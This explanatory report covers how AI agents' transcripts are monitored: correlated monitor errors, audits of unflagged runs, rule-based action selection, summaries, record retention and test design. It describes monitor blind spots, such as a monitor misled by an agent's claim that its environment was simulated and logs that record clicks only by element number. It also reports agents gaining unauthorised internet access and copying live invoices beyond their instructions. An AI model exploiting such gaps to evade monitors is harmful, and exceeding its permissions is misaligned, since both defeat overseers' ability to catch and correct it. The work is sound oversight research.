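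Monitors from different developers may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, and sharing a developer added only about two percentage points to the rate of agreement. These figures can't predict how often two monitors will miss the same breach, because that is a different kind of error from choosing the same wrong answer.

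Overseers may fail together less often if they read different evidence. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on transcripts of incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. The monitors missed one incident because they accepted the agent's reasoning that its environment was simulated. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might make the same mistake, but one that read only network logs couldn't be misled in that way. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested a rule that required payments to be approved by monitors with at least two separate sources of evidence. The rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%. However, somebody has to build and maintain the separate sources.

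### Checking the runs that nobody flagged

A team that reads only flagged transcripts can't tell how many cases its screening missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But applying these rates to all 500 patients gives about 67 cases among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the scan detected an estimated 57% of all cases.

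A few cases can change this correction greatly. If the 40 biopsies had found one case instead of five, the corrected hit rate would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%.

In the two-stage example, the 895 unflagged transcripts include about four bad ones. If reviewers read a random 50 of the 895 in full, which takes about eight hours, they have a 16% chance of catching one. Over 20 such batches they would expect to catch three or four, each representing about 24 missed cases. Three or four catches are enough to show that the screening misses many bad transcripts, but too few to measure its hit rate precisely.

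*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows how to calculate a guaranteed minimum hit rate from a random sample of the items that a filter excluded. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the team fixed the filter before seeing them. If the team adjusts the filter in response to the sample, it needs a fresh sample to measure the new filter.

At the largest companies, people who read random transcripts can find only common failures. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. After automated filtering and summarising, people read about 50. If they drew 10 of those 50 at random from unflagged transcripts, a year of clean results would rule out only rates above 0.6%, which could still leave 300,000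 bad transcripts a week. To find rarer failures, the company would also need planted cases or a stronger automated monitor.

### Selecting actions with rules

The first stage can be a fixed rule instead of a summary. After the incidents in its evaluations, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million the scan selected. This process found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but four out of four is consistent with a true hit rate as low as 47%.

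*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses rules to choose which of an agent's actions an AI auditor should examine before they run. A rule can select an action by its type or wording, or by what came before it. For example, a rule might select an outgoing message if the agent has already read sensitive data.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, receives the task, the rules that applied and the agent's most recent records. Everything the agent wrote and all messages from other agents appear in full, but ordinary tool results, such as web pages, are cut short. The system flags a run after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious".

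Another copy of the model refined the rules and the auditor's instructions by studying misses and false alarms on development runs. Zhang and colleagues scored each revision by subtracting the false-alarm rate and a small penalty for tokens from the hit rate, and kept it only if the score rose. They then tested the system on 149 new runs, 81 of them unsafe, from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. The d′ values below follow from the two error rates.

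| What the auditor examines | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 2.08 | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 0.79 | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the refined rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.17 | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The refined system used 69% fewer tokens than auditing every action and separated safe from unsafe runs about equally well. It caught fewer unsafe runs mainly because it flagged runs less readily. Under the cost rule, if 1% of runs were unsafe, auditing everything would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 67 times as bad as a false alarm, even before counting the extra tokens. That figure is rough because the difference in false alarms comes from only four of the 68 safe runs.

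Several details make the detection figures less impressive. Anthropic's safety filters refused 15 of the refined system's 347 audit requests, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Fourteen of the system's 59 correct detections depend on refusals alone. Without those refusals, its hit rate could be as low as 55.6%, below the 64.2% for auditing everything. In one case, removing one word from the task stopped the refusal. The false-alarm rate was 24.2% on a separate validation set, four times the rate on the test set. Zhang and colleagues also excluded runs where the benchmark's two labels disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

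Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the refined system missed. In five of them, the refined system's auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. In the other five, the rules didn't select the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks logged only by element number, so the rules had no information about what the agent had clicked. Recording the text of each button would have added only a few words per click.

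A company's rules for sorting activity may also accidentally send high-risk work to weaker monitors, as Charnock and colleagues warn. A team's random sample should therefore include cases that no rule selects.

### What a summary should keep

A summary can lose the same kind of detail as a log that identifies clicks by number. The experiments suggest five things to keep.

| What to keep | Example from the billing run | Cost |
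|---|---|---|
| The exact instructions and permissions | "Use the test database only" | Long instructions take up space in every summary |
| A link from each statement to its source | "Step 32" | The team has to store the original |
| The agent, person or system each fact concerns | "The main agent copied invoices from the live database" | Repetitive wording, and possibly personal names |
| The tool results that later steps depend on | "The command returned 40,000 customer invoices" | The summariser has to recognise which results matter |
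| A mark wherever text is missing | "Several thousand lines of output removed at step 33" | Monitors may become more suspicious |

Linking a finding to the messages that support it is easy. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), an example program that looks for failed commands returns the message number, the command and the tool. Another cites message 3, where an agent refused, and message 7, where it continued, to support its verdict. A reviewer can use these message numbers to check either result in seconds.

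Naming the entity and keeping tool results have the best experimental support. Labels naming the entity reduced false alarms for three of Chen and colleagues' monitors, and restoring tool results helped Han and colleagues' Llama monitor tell faulty plans from correct ones. A summariser can usually drop most of a long result if it keeps the identifiers, amounts and any error messages.

Marking gaps in a log lets an overseer ask for the missing text, but a monitor may still treat the gaps as suspicious. Han and colleagues' monitors did so even when told not to. A team that adds marks should therefore measure false alarms again and let the monitor request the original text.

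Even good summaries may omit something important. Mohl and colleagues describe an automated audit of scientific benchmarks in which adding full transcripts raised one model's hit rate from 83.3% to 91.7%. On a second benchmark, only summaries were available, and adding them gave inconsistent results. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against summaries.

### Keeping the full record

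Storing full transcripts lets a team ask questions it hadn't thought of when it wrote the summaries. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review that depended on raw transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 screened every message people sent during the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the other 62, plus a random 30 from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Summaries written for another purpose might not have contained enough detail for this search.

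Transcripts also need to be kept long enough for someone to discover a problem. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's evaluations happened in January 2026, and the company identified it in August. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, it might never have found the incident.

Text takes up fairly little space. At about four bytes per token, ten million transcripts of 50,000 tokens each need about two terabytes. Screenshots and very long runs need much more. Mohl and colleagues note that agent evaluations can use 100 million to a billion tokens per task, which is up to about four gigabytes of text.

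Privacy is often a stronger reason to delete records. In the billing run, the tool result at step 33 may contain the customer invoices that the agent should never have copied. Storing the full transcript keeps another copy of them even after the agent deletes its own at step 58, and anyone who gains access to the monitoring archive could read it.

A team could reduce this risk by keeping requests, reasoning and commands for a long time and deleting bulky results sooner. It could also replace each deleted result with its size and a cryptographic fingerprint. If investigators later found a file of invoices, they could use the fingerprint to check whether it matched the agent's copy exactly. But if no copy survived, they couldn't recover the result's contents.

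Restricting access is another option. When Anthropic let outside researchers study how people use its models, it kept the raw data on its own servers and gave the researchers only aggregated results. This protects users, but outsiders can't check the results against the transcripts. An evaluator who needs to verify individual flags would have to work inside the company or receive a redacted sample.

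### Testing a channel

To measure how a shorter record affects detection, a team can give one monitor the same labelled transcripts in several forms, such as the full text, a truncated log and a summary. The team should set a separate threshold for each form on one set of transcripts, then measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate on another. As in the proposed test of human reviewers, each misbehaving run needs a closely matched run with acceptable behaviour, and whoever writes the summaries must not know which is which.

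To estimate a rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the team needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² transcripts.

| Rate to estimate | Margin | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 0.5 points | about 1,500 acceptable |
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 1 point | about 1,800 acceptable |
| Hit rate of 75% | 5 points | about 290 misbehaving |
| Hit rate of 75% | 8.5 points | about 100 misbehaving |

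At 50,000 tokens each, 1,500 full transcripts come to 75 million tokens. People would need 250 hours to read them at ten minutes each.

Using the same transcripts in every channel makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a monitor catches 225 of 300 bad runs from full transcripts and 180 from summaries, a difference of 15 percentage points. If the two channels used different runs, the margin of error on that difference would be about 7.4 points. If they used the same runs, and the monitor caught 60 only from the full transcripts and 15 only from the summaries, the margin would be 5.4 points.

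Unnoticed misbehaviour in transcripts assumed to be acceptable can inflate a monitor's measured false-alarm rate. If 15 of 1,500 ordinary runs contain such misbehaviour, a monitor that catches 75% of misbehaviour and has an actual false-alarm rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of 1.7%. A person should therefore read each apparent false alarm before the team counts it, which takes a few hours.

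Human review needs its own test. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving staff deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and reporting the share they override. The test also needs to include sound proposals, to measure how many of them staff reject.

The hit rate applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour in the test. According to *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, before a company deploys an agent, it needs to know how likely the monitor is to miss the transcript containing the agent's first dangerous action. No real examples of that action exist yet, so the team should build test cases by several methods, including optimised attacks, and report a separate hit rate for each method. An average would depend on how many cases the team made by each method.
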